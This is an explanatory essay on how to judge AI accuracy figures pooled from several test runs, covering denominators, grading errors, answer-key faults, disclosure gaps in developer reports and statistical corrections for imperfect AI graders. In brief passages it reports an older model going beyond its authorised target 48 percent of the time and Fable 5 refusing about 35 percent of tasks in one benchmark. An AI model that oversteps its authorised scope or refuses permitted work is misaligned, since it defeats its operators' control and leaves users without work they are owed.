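# Judging AI accuracy figures pooled from many test runs

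## What a pooled accuracy figure is

An AI system's accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers counted. To get a pooled accuracy, testers add up the correct answers from several tests and divide by the total number of answers counted in those tests. A figure like "95 percent accurate" is often calculated this way. It is in a way a plain measurement, but testers make many choices before they divide, and none of those choices can be seen in the final percentage.

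Testing AI by score goes back to the late 1980s. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had spent years funding researchers who promised to solve translation or object recognition quickly and never came close, so it needed a way to tell whether a project was making progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), it set concrete tasks, published data for building systems, and scored each system on further data that its builders had not seen. MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, is a famous test of this kind. Current methods identify the right digit about 99.87 percent of the time, and researchers now regard the test as solved. Tests of today's language models work in much the same way, though an item may now be a legal question or a piece of software to repair.

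### From a question to a percentage

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) reduces a test to three operations: selecting the items, scoring each response, and aggregating the scores. In practice, someone also has to get the responses out of the system and decide which of them count.

An item is one question, document or task that the testers give the system. A test set is a fixed collection of items, and a benchmark is a published test set. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains evaluation software called Inspect. In one of the small datasets in UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, an item asks how to store passwords securely for a login system. The target answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. An answer key is the list of target answers for a whole test set.

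The testers then write the prompt, the text that presents the item to the system, and collect the response. A run is one pass of a system through a test set under stated settings. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns that two hosting companies can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, and that letting a model reason for longer generally improves its performance. A score therefore describes a model together with its prompt, settings and host. Terms vary between publishers. The Network uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations and "trial" for a single attempt at an item, while in Inspect an item is called a "sample".

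Next, a grader marks each response right or wrong. The grader can be a person, a program or another AI model. For a multiple-choice question, a short program can compare the chosen letter with the key. The password question is harder to mark because a good answer may share few words with the target, so UK AISI's example has an AI model judge whether the two match. Mathematics poses a milder form of the same problem, since 2x+3 and 3+2x are the same answer but different strings of characters.

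Some responses never get a mark because the system crashes or runs out of time, or because the software cannot read a verdict in the grader's output. The testers must then decide whether to count these responses in the denominator, the number of answers they divide by. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items. The system gets the first right and the second wrong, the scoring code fails on the third, and the AI grader gives no readable verdict on the fourth. If the run continues after the failure, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, one right out of two scored. If the third item had instead failed while the system was still working on it, and the testers had turned on an option to score unfinished work, a mark of "incorrect" would count in the denominator and the accuracy would be one in three.

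Usually, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and accuracy is the mean of these scores. Hofmann and colleagues point out that this treats all items alike, so a correct answer to an easy question adds as much as a correct answer to a hard one. If the system attempted each item several times, the testers first combine those attempts into one score per item, and the rule they use to combine them changes what the test measures.

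With several test sets there is one more step. Write c for the number of correct answers in a test set and n for the number counted. Over k test sets,

pooled accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ).

The alternative is to calculate c/n for each test set and average the results, so that each set counts equally whatever its size. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* offers both methods for items that the testers have grouped, with pooling as the default. Both methods produce a single percentage called accuracy.

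### The example claim

This claim and its counts are invented. A vendor says its document-reading assistant is "95 percent accurate", based on four test runs, one for each type of document. Each document is one item. "Attempted" is the number of documents the testers gave the assistant, "scored" is the number on which the grader reached a verdict, and "correct" is the number the grader marked right.

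| Document type | Attempted | Scored | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invoices | 1,600 | 1,560 | 1,529 |
| Contracts | 300 | 270 | 227 |
| Handwritten forms | 80 | 56 | 40 |
| Foreign-language papers | 20 | 14 | 9 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **1,900** | **1,805** |

The vendor's headline divides the last total by the one before it:

1,805 / 1,900 = 0.950, or 95.0 percent.

The denominator here is the 1,900 scored answers. The vendor's sentence, "95 percent accurate", contains neither that number nor any other in the table.

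### Who produces such figures

In the example the vendor did its own counting, but other organisations do it too. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its main audience is technical staff at organisations that develop or deploy AI systems and at third-party evaluators. The intended readers of the resulting reports include business decision-makers and procurement specialists, who may never see an individual test item.

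Governments also test models. In April 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose trained parameters anyone can download, and its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the leading ones. In another comparison, of seven models, NIST defines accuracy as the percentage of tasks solved and reports it separately for each benchmark. One model solved 63.0 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, and 91.9 percent of those in OTIS-AIME 2025, a mathematics benchmark. A pooled figure would have hidden that difference.

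A newer NIST programme presents itself as a neutral third party. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them on data it keeps private so that developers cannot train models on the questions. NIST (2026) promises to state the dataset, task, model, metric, scores and uncertainty for each result it displays. The programme opened in July 2026 with only three tests and results from a single model.

The newest producers are AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, including running experiments and writing up the results. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five consecutive studies that an agent took from research question to finished paper with no research input from humans. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026), agents worked on the questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering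 unaided, but the human experts who judged the results rejected both.

### Three claims that may rest on one figure

People may cite the pooled percentage as a record of what happened in the test runs, as a forecast of how the system would do on similar items, or as a forecast of how it will do in actual use.

The record is the narrowest of these. In the example, it is that the grader marked 1,805 of 1,900 scored answers correct over four runs. Whether that is true depends only on the bookkeeping, not on any theory about documents in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that a benchmark score measures, at best, performance on a specific dataset and a specific problem. Any wider inference needs extra premises, which they write as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M and assumptions A together yield the inference I. Wider inferences require defending more assumptions.

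People usually go on to use the figure to forecast accuracy on similar items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across all potential items similar to them. For the invented assistant, benchmark accuracy covers the particular invoices, contracts, forms and papers in the four test sets, and generalized accuracy covers the much larger stock of documents that those test sets represent.

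According to NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied AI 800-3, evaluators often publish a single accuracy figure that could refer to either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, and may not make clear which one they mean. An estimate of generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because it has to allow for the other items testers could have picked. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

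Even benchmark accuracy describes slightly more than the recorded answers, because a language model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that some of this variation persists when testers set the model's deliberate randomness to zero. A single run is therefore a sample of the system's performance on those items, and repeating it unchanged might give a slightly different count.

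Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify generalizing from the tested items to similar ones, though weaker conditions may be enough. The test items must be independent of the system, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from the same population, and there must be enough of them. The second condition is difficult because nobody can test it directly and because items can look similar without coming from the same population. The standard example is from 2019, when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by copying the original procedure for gathering pictures. Existing models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, although their ranking held. Recht's team attributed the drop to subtle shifts in data collection. More recent image collections, one of them from 2026,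 have also produced large drops in score and stable rankings. Stable rankings don't help a reviewer who has one percentage and no rival system to compare it with, because the score itself may be much lower on similar items.

The forecast about use goes furthest beyond the test results. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) separates four things that such arguments tend to conflate: the responses on the benchmark, the outputs of a product built on the model, the work after human review, and the consequences once an organisation acts on it. The score covers only the first. In the example, an accounts department would use the assistant inside larger software, with its own scans and its own suppliers' invoices, and clerks would correct some of the output and accept the rest. The four runs included none of this. Freiesleben and Zezulka would also have the buyer ask whether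 the rule for acting on the score reflects real costs and benefits, whether it is fair across subgroups, and whether it does wider harm.

Reynolds argues that adding a second study often fails to fill the gap, because two well-supported steps do not automatically make a well-supported chain. Suppose one study shows that the assistant reads fresh invoices well, and another shows that clerks at some firm catch most of the errors in typed data. Even if both studies are sound, those clerks might not catch the assistant's errors, which may look nothing like a typist's.

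## What developers disclose and what a reviewer should ask for

Any such chain starts from the counts, and published claims rarely include them. For example, a table printed in June by the trade magazine R&D World (2026) gives Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that month, a score of 95.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the software engineering benchmark mentioned above. The table has no column for the number of tasks or attempts. It also mixes different set-ups. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, some cells hold one score for a single agent and another for several agents working together. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, only the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carries a note, "with Codex CLI", which refers to OpenAI's own coding program. The magazine took its figures from two Anthropic reports and OpenAI's launch materials, so a reader has to look there for the counts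 and set-up behind the 95.0.

### What developers publish

A developer usually publishes its scores twice, first on a short launch page written for customers and again in a technical report called a system card. A recent system card from Anthropic runs to more than 200 pages.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model it launched in September 2026, opens with scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, 99.9 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a security test. The opening paragraph gives no item counts or number of runs. Further down, OpenAI attaches conditions to some of its figures. It reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. It also reports that an older model, without the safeguards used in production, went beyond its authorised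 target 48 percent of the time.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 with a table of fourteen benchmarks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, compared the table with the launch and pricing pages and found that the cybersecurity and biology scores in the Fable column belong to Mythos, which most customers cannot use. Seven rows have a dash instead of a score for one or other rival model. A chart of two models formalising a mathematical proof comes from "a single run per model", according to its caption. Anthropic disclosed these things, but captions tend to get lost when people copy numbers into presentations.

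System cards are much more useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before 5.2, describes a standard set-up in which the model works at its highest reasoning effort with default sampling settings, and scores are averaged over five trials. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and generally took rival models' figures from public leaderboards or their developers' reports.

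The entry for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, shows how much a developer can disclose in a paragraph. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent over 15 trials per task, or 990 trials in all. Anthropic names the program the model worked through and gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, which measures how far chance typically moves a score. It also quotes the public leaderboard's results for two other Claude models. The leaderboard lists 51.8 percent for one, where Anthropic measured 52.3, and 44.5 percent for the other, where Anthropic measured 42.0. This is perhaps the most valuable part of the entry, because readers can compare the company's figures with separately published ones.

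Anthropic also reports where it changed a test. It dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because even the original programs failed too many of the checks. For a physics benchmark of 71 problems, it had experts correct 31 problem statements that were ambiguous, incomplete or misprinted. Both decisions look sensible, but the ProgramBench entry does not list the dropped tasks. The corrected physics test is an internal version, so its scores are not comparable with scores on the original.

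Even a long report can attach a score to the wrong system. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high".

A further complication with Fable 5 was that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over when a safeguard stopped a request. Asterisks in the launch table, which The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reproduces, mark the scores that this lowered. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments. Outside testers therefore compared Fable 5 with other models twice, once on the tasks it had completed alone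 and once with the mixed ones included. They needed the software's log to separate the two groups, because the switch to Opus 4.8 happened partway through a task and was recorded in a separate log entry, not in the response. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, an outside evaluator's page on the current version, includes both the effort level and the fallback setting in the model's label, which is a simple way to keep the conditions attached to the score.

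### How common the gaps are

One company's reports are weak evidence about general practice. The best source on general practice is *Evaluation Cards*, a June 2026 study by Reuel, Chim and colleagues. They collected about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from the output of common evaluation programs, leaderboards and direct contributions. To decide what a good report should contain, the team reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about what they need.

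The team's software then checks whether each result in the records includes the settings needed to rerun the test, how much of the benchmark's documentation exists, who reported the result, and whether results from different set-ups or reporters agree.

The first check covers each combination of model, benchmark and metric, and its standard is low. The record of an ordinary test must include only two settings: the temperature, which controls the deliberate randomness in a model's output, and the maximum length of a response. The record of an agent test must also include the surrounding software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. Hardware and random seeds are not required. Even so, 96.5 percent of the 50,461 combinations lacked at least one required field. The maximum length was missing from 95.6 percent and the temperature from 93.9 percent. All the agent records lacked the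 plan and the limits. Benchmark documentation was also thin, with the median benchmark providing 10.7 percent of the information required by the team's 28-field form.

Reuel and colleagues also compared developers with outsiders on 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported. On average, the developers' entries contained 0.0 percent of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries contained only 16.6 percent. The gap cannot come from developers choosing different tests, because both sides reported on the same pairs. But the 0.0 percent may overstate how secretive developers are, because some of the gap may come from how the database was filled. Evaluation programs can export their settings automatically, whereas a developer's score may come from a table on a web page, and a field stays blank if nobody captured it. Anthropic's "default sampling settings", for example, discloses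 something but would not supply a number for the temperature field.

Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2 percent had results from only one party. Many results came from outside leaderboards rather than the developer. The developer was the only source most often for agent benchmarks (15.1 percent) and general benchmarks (12.5 percent), and rarely for safety benchmarks (0.8 percent).

Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 groups, or 51.9 percent. That rate holds only for those 181 groups. Reuel and colleagues report such a divergence in 7.2 percent of all pairs with more than one reporting party. The threshold is also the same for every benchmark and makes no allowance for chance, so two sound tests on a small benchmark could exceed it. Still, disagreement between testers is common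 enough to take seriously, and a reader with one score from one source, as is nearly always the case, cannot tell whether it exists.

The study also shows that a headline score can leave unclear what was measured. Reuel and colleagues give the example of the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known mathematics benchmark. In their database, this score is the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced-mathematics part of a test called MATH-500. The short name "MATH" could equally have referred to several other measurements.

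### What official guidance asks for

NIST's voluntary draft guidance, AI 800-2, has three groups of practices, for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until March 31, 2026. Later documents, including the international network's guide of July 2026, still cite the January draft.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guide for outside evaluators, and the guide does not cover how to interpret results, so it helps a reviewer indirectly. Testers often adjust their prompts or marking rules after seeing early outputs, and the Network usefully asks them to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A vendor that followed this advice would have a record of how it arrived at 95 percent.

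The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has an appendix that, according to the Network, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the test must measure what the testers intended, its result must carry over to real conditions, and someone else must be able to get the same result. The code addresses providers of general-purpose models, so it probably wouldn't cover a vendor that builds a document reader on another company's model.

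None of this gives an ordinary buyer the vendor's files. The buyer has to ask for them, preferably before signing a contract.

### The request to send

TAIRC's *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims*, a newsletter essay, proposes a test for what belongs in such a request. Imagine that a piece of information is missing, and ask whether a reasonable reader could then reach a different conclusion about the system. If so, the information is material. Six things pass that test for the example claim, here in rough order of value:

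1. The item-level record, with one row for each of the 2,000 documents showing its type, the run, the assistant's response, the correct answer and the mark.
2. A dated list of every run on these test sets, including repeated and abandoned ones.
3. The reason why each of the 100 unscored documents has no mark, and a list of any documents that the testers removed beforehand.
4. The exact system tested: the model and its version, the host, the prompt, the settings, the tools, and any second model that supplied some of the answers.
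5. The marking rules, including the answer key, the grader's instructions and who or what the grader was.
6. The rule that turned four test sets into one percentage.

A reviewer should ask for the item-level record first, because with it they can do much of the remaining work alone. They can count the 1,805 correct answers, re-mark a sample, look for duplicate documents and see which types of document the errors fall in. If the vendor supplies only the four-row table from the first section, the reviewer can check the addition and see that invoices dominate, but has to take every mark on trust. If the vendor withholds the table too, the reviewer can only report the vendor's claim of "95 percent accurate". That figure could come from a very small test, since one error in 19 documents is an accuracy of 94.7 percent, which rounds to 95.

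A perfect item-level record might still cover only the best four runs out of twenty, so the second thing to request is a list of all the runs. Its dates and run numbers are fairly easy to check against software logs or bills from the company that hosts the model. Without the list, 1,805 out of 1,900 is still a valid record of the four runs, but nobody outside the vendor can tell whether those runs were typical. A reviewer should also ask for a written statement that no other runs took place, which an honest vendor can supply with almost no effort.

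The reasons for missing marks show whether the testers' own software lost a document or the assistant failed to read it, which have very different implications for a buyer. If the vendor won't give reasons, the reviewer can still use the totals for attempted and scored documents to count the missing answers and work out a best and a worst case. Documents that the testers removed before the first run are harder to account for, since they appear in no total. Anthropic's ProgramBench entry is a reasonable model here because it gives the number removed and the rule for removing them.

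An accuracy figure applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical trained parameters, yet on Terminal-Bench 4.0 Anthropic measured 55.8 percent for one and 60.9 percent for the other, presumably in large part because of the safeguards. A vendor that keeps its configuration secret has shown at most that some version of the assistant once reached 95 percent. The buyer can run a few hundred of its own documents through the product it would receive, which may be a better test for its purposes. The version still matters after the purchase, and TAIRC argues that a claim should be reviewed whenever the model, the prompt, the tools or the scoring method changes materially.

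Marking rules matter most when the item-level record is missing, because a reviewer who has the record can work out most of the rules by reading a hundred marked answers. A reviewer with neither the rules nor the record can't tell what "correct" means. For example, an invoice with the right total and the wrong date might count as right, wrong or half right.

The combining rule is last because a reviewer can often reconstruct it. With the correct and scored counts for each document type, they can calculate both the pooled accuracy and the average of the per-type accuracies, and see which is 95.0. A vendor's refusal to disclose the rule is a problem only if the vendor also withholds the counts.

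### Reasons for refusing, and partial remedies

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this, such as keeping test questions out of models' training data. The Network recommends private questions for that reason. Outside testers share this concern. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention policy would have exposed its private test set. This is a good reason to keep questions off the internet, at least while the test is in use. It is a weaker reason to withhold them from a single reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, and it hardly applies to the list of runs, the settings or the combining rule, which reveal no questions.

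Cost is a serious obstacle to new runs. Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5.2 at maximum effort cost $26.54 and took about 44 minutes per task on its own set of tests. At that rate, a thousand tasks, each attempted five times, would cost about $133,000. Reading invoices should be far cheaper, but a buyer of an advanced agent can't expect the developer to repeat everything on request. But the six requests above are mostly for files that should already exist. If a vendor objects that assembling the record would be too expensive, it may never have kept one, in which case it can't check its own 95 percent figure either.

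Privacy is probably the best objection in the example. Invoices and handwritten forms contain names, addresses and bank details that belong to the vendor's customers. The vendor could delete the documents and responses from the file and keep only a number, a document type, a run and a mark in each row. A reviewer could then repeat the count and compare document types, but could not re-mark the responses. To allow re-marking, the vendor might redact a sample or let the reviewer read documents on its premises.

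An outside auditor can go further without making anything public. TAIRC proposes that the published record state that restricted evidence exists, why access is limited, who may examine it, which parts of the claim depend on it and what independent checks have taken place. The audit can be small. If the auditor re-marks 100 of the assistant's scored answers, chosen at random, and 3 percent of all the marks are wrong, the sample will contain at least one wrong mark about 95 times in 100. This works only if the auditor draws the sample, since a vendor could pick 100 easy invoices.

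The buyer should also find out who paid the auditor and what the auditor examined. Outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group METR, tested Fable 5.2 before its release. Vonk points out that they tested it for safety, and that the fourteen rows of scores in the launch table are Anthropic's own measurements. A vendor can truthfully call its system externally tested even if nobody outside the company has checked its accuracy figure.

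## Checking how answers were marked right or wrong

The 1,805 correct answers in the example claim are the ones a grader marked right, and graders make mistakes. The answer key may contain errors, the program that extracts the answer from the system's text may pick the wrong words, and an AI model used as a grader may accept bad answers or reject good ones. Each of these errors changes the percentage even though the system stays the same.

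In a September 2026 audit, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues ran ten models on eight published cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They checked each benchmark's questions, prompt, running of the model, marking and final score for choices that change the score without any change in the model's ability, and found 15 kinds of failure. Where they could, they kept the models' stored responses and changed only the marking, so any change in score came from the marking. Some of the 15 fall outside this section, such as dropping unreadable answers from the count. They also found that the audit's tests largely overlap.

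### Errors in the answer key

One of the audited questions asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The correct answer is 52 bytes, but the answer key lists 60, so a model that answers correctly gets no credit.

To find such errors, Berriche and colleagues flagged questions on which at least half the models agreed on an answer different from the one in the answer key. An AI model restricted to authoritative security sources then checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions. It found the key wrong on 238 of them, or 23.8 percent, and right on 653, or about two-thirds. The 23.8 percent is not an error rate for the benchmarks as a whole, because only flagged questions were checked. A vendor that wants to overturn marks needs better evidence than the opinion of other models, since the key was usually right even when at least half of them agreed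 on a different answer.

Estimates for whole benchmarks are lower. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-language model, cites an estimate that 6.49 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors. For an Arabic counterpart, ArabicMMLU, it cites a practical ceiling of about 96 percent on scores because of wrong answer keys. Such errors tend to last because benchmark builders seldom revisit their labels and later builders copy them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical screen for these errors. Of the items it flagged, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Revised benchmarks may still contain errors. The expert who reviewed questions for *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found 16 invalid ones that an earlier revision had missed.

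Errors in the answer key matter most when measured accuracy is high, because there are few failures. Suppose the key for the example claim is wrong on 2 percent of the 1,900 scored documents, or 38, and the assistant read all 38 correctly. Those documents would make up 40 percent of its 95 failures, and its true accuracy would be 97 percent. For an assistant that scored 60 percent, the same 38 documents would be only 5 percent of the failures. Errors in the key can also inflate the assistant's score. If the vendor drafted the key with an earlier version of the same product, both may misread the same documents. If the assistant made the same mistake as the key on all 38, its true accuracy would be 93 percent.

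A reviewer should ask how the vendor made the answer key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an audit of MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. The auditors found wrong values taken from patient notes and wrong rules for adding up a score. For some questions, the notes did not contain the answer, and the auditors proposed "not available" as the correct response. An answer key for invoices needs the same option, since some invoices have no due date.

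Software benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key, and count a model's repair as correct if the repaired program passes them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reviews the 138 problems, out of 500, that one of the company's older models did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the problem never mentioned, such as the name of a function, and so rejected repairs that worked. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

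Scores have risen a good deal since then. R&D World lists 95.0 percent for Claude Fable 5, which means it solved 475 problems and failed 25. Even if all 25 failures were among the 82 faulty problems, the model passed 57 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. Some of the reviewers may have been too strict, and newer models may be better at guessing what a test requires. But a score above the ceiling set by faulty problems is also a reason to suspect memorised answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, so those tasks must have been in the models' training data.

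OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks and human engineers counted 249, so the audit has a margin of error. Some tasks' tests checked too little and let incomplete repairs pass. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) mentions similar work on the original SWE-Bench, in which extra tests exposed incorrect repairs that the benchmark had accepted.

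### Extracting the answer from free text

A response usually contains more than the answer, and the grading program has to find the relevant part. RedSage-Bench, one of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks, comes with three methods for doing this, none of them marked as official. Exact match requires the whole response to equal the answer key, while prefix match only requires the response to begin with it. Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, often gave the right letter and then kept writing, so its stored responses scored 0.3 percent under exact match and 80.0 percent under prefix match.

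Testers can also ignore the written answer and count the option the model rates most likely as its choice. Gemma-4, an open model from Google, scored 45.7 percent on RedSage-Bench when judged by its written answers and 86.6 percent when judged by its probabilities. Another open model, Qwen3.6, did better on written answers, with 85.9 percent compared with 59.2 percent on probabilities. Berriche and colleagues consider neither method better in general. The choice is easier for the example claim, because a customer of the document assistant would receive written answers.

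A grading program can mark an error message as a correct answer. In the SecEval benchmark, a limit on response length was below the minimum that GPT-5.4's host accepted, so every request failed. The software stored the error messages as responses and searched them for the letters A to D. A few letters matched the answer key by chance, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 percent. With a higher limit, it scored 81.4 percent.

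These are the extreme cases. Among the models affected by the choice of extraction method, the median difference was 1.3 points, and GPT-5.4 scored between 90.2 and 90.7 percent under all three RedSage-Bench methods. The largest gaps came from models that did not follow the requested format. A vendor whose product scored 0.3 percent would surely look for a bug, but an error of one or two points in either direction is easier to miss, and at 95 percent accuracy it is a large share of the remaining failures. With the item-level record, a reviewer can compare the extracted answer with the full response and quickly see whether, for example, the program rejected "EUR 1,250.00" because the key had "1250".

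### AI models as graders

Because an AI grader can match differently worded answers, as in the password example, it avoids much of the extraction problem. It is also fast. Berriche and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 486,620 responses, which would take a person about four working years at one response a minute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also cites consistency as an advantage of automated grading, since the same criteria apply to every model, while human markers may get tired or start to apply the criteria differently from one another. It warns, however, that automation can lead testers to focus on whatever a machine can easily score.

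Berriche and colleagues checked their grader in three ways. People agreed with it on all 80 decisions in a random sample. A sample of that size can miss an error rate of two or three percent, so the team also checked 120 difficult cases, in which the grader had found no answer or had disagreed with a simple extraction program. The grader was right on 113 of them. A second AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with 99.6 percent of the verdicts it re-marked. This last check is weaker than it looks, because two AI graders may agree by making the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

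Consistent marking also doesn't guarantee that a grader agrees with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small graders whose marks were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

Other graders have done much worse. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested AI graders on feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The graders accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Judging an explanation of a programming error is probably harder than comparing an answer with a key, so a grader of invoice readings should do better. Still, the result shows that a grader can accept nearly all right answers and miss most wrong ones.

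A reviewer needs to know a grader's sensitivity, which is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Vendors may instead report only how often the grader agrees with people, which is nearly useless when most answers are right. If 95 percent of the answers are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 95 percent of the time.

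### Correcting the score for an imperfect grader

The answers that a grader marks right are a mixture of right answers it accepted and wrong answers it let through:

observed accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where an imperfect test gives a distorted count of the people who have a disease. Suppose the grader in the example claim accepts 99 percent of right answers and rejects only half of the wrong ones. Then

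(0.95 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.49 = 0.918, or 91.8 percent.

About 1,745 of the 1,900 answers are right and 155 are wrong. The grader accepts about 1,728 of the right answers and 77 of the wrong ones, which adds up to the vendor's 1,805. The grader misses half of the wrong answers, yet it would agree with a perfect human marker on 95 percent of all the answers.

The result depends heavily on specificity. If the grader rejected 90 percent of wrong answers, the true accuracy would be 95.5 percent, slightly above the vendor's figure. If it rejected 25 percent, the true accuracy would be 83.3 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw score overstates accuracy when the true accuracy is below a certain threshold and understates it above that threshold. For a grader with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity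 of 70 percent, the threshold is 75 percent. For the grader in the example it is 98 percent, so the vendor's figure is almost certainly too high.

Specificity is hard to measure in a good system because only wrong answers can be used to measure it, and there are few of them. If a reviewer re-marks 100 of the 1,900 answers at random, about eight will be truly wrong. If the grader rejected four of those eight, the estimated specificity is 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 78 percent. Such an interval is computed so that it would contain the true value in 95 of 100 repeated samples. Putting the two ends of the interval into the formula gives true accuracies of about 80 and 95 percent. The reviewer can't solve this by re-marking only rejected answers, because any errors among them are ones the grader caught. The reviewer could plant known errors among the answers,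 but the grader may spot those more easily than real ones.

Lee and colleagues propose that anyone reporting AI-graded results should correct the score and give a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test and the hand-marked sample. In their simulations, with 1,000 test answers and 200 hand-marked ones, these intervals contained the true accuracy about 95 percent of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy. They also propose hand-marking a small pilot sample to learn which kind of error the grader makes, then hand-marking more answers where the uncertainty is greatest.

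*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines a weakness in this correction. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a measure of the grader's quality called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the estimates, which makes the corrected accuracy too unreliable to use. For instance, with a specificity of 25 percent, changing the sensitivity from 99 to 96 percent moves the corrected accuracy in the example from 83.3 to 95.2 percent.

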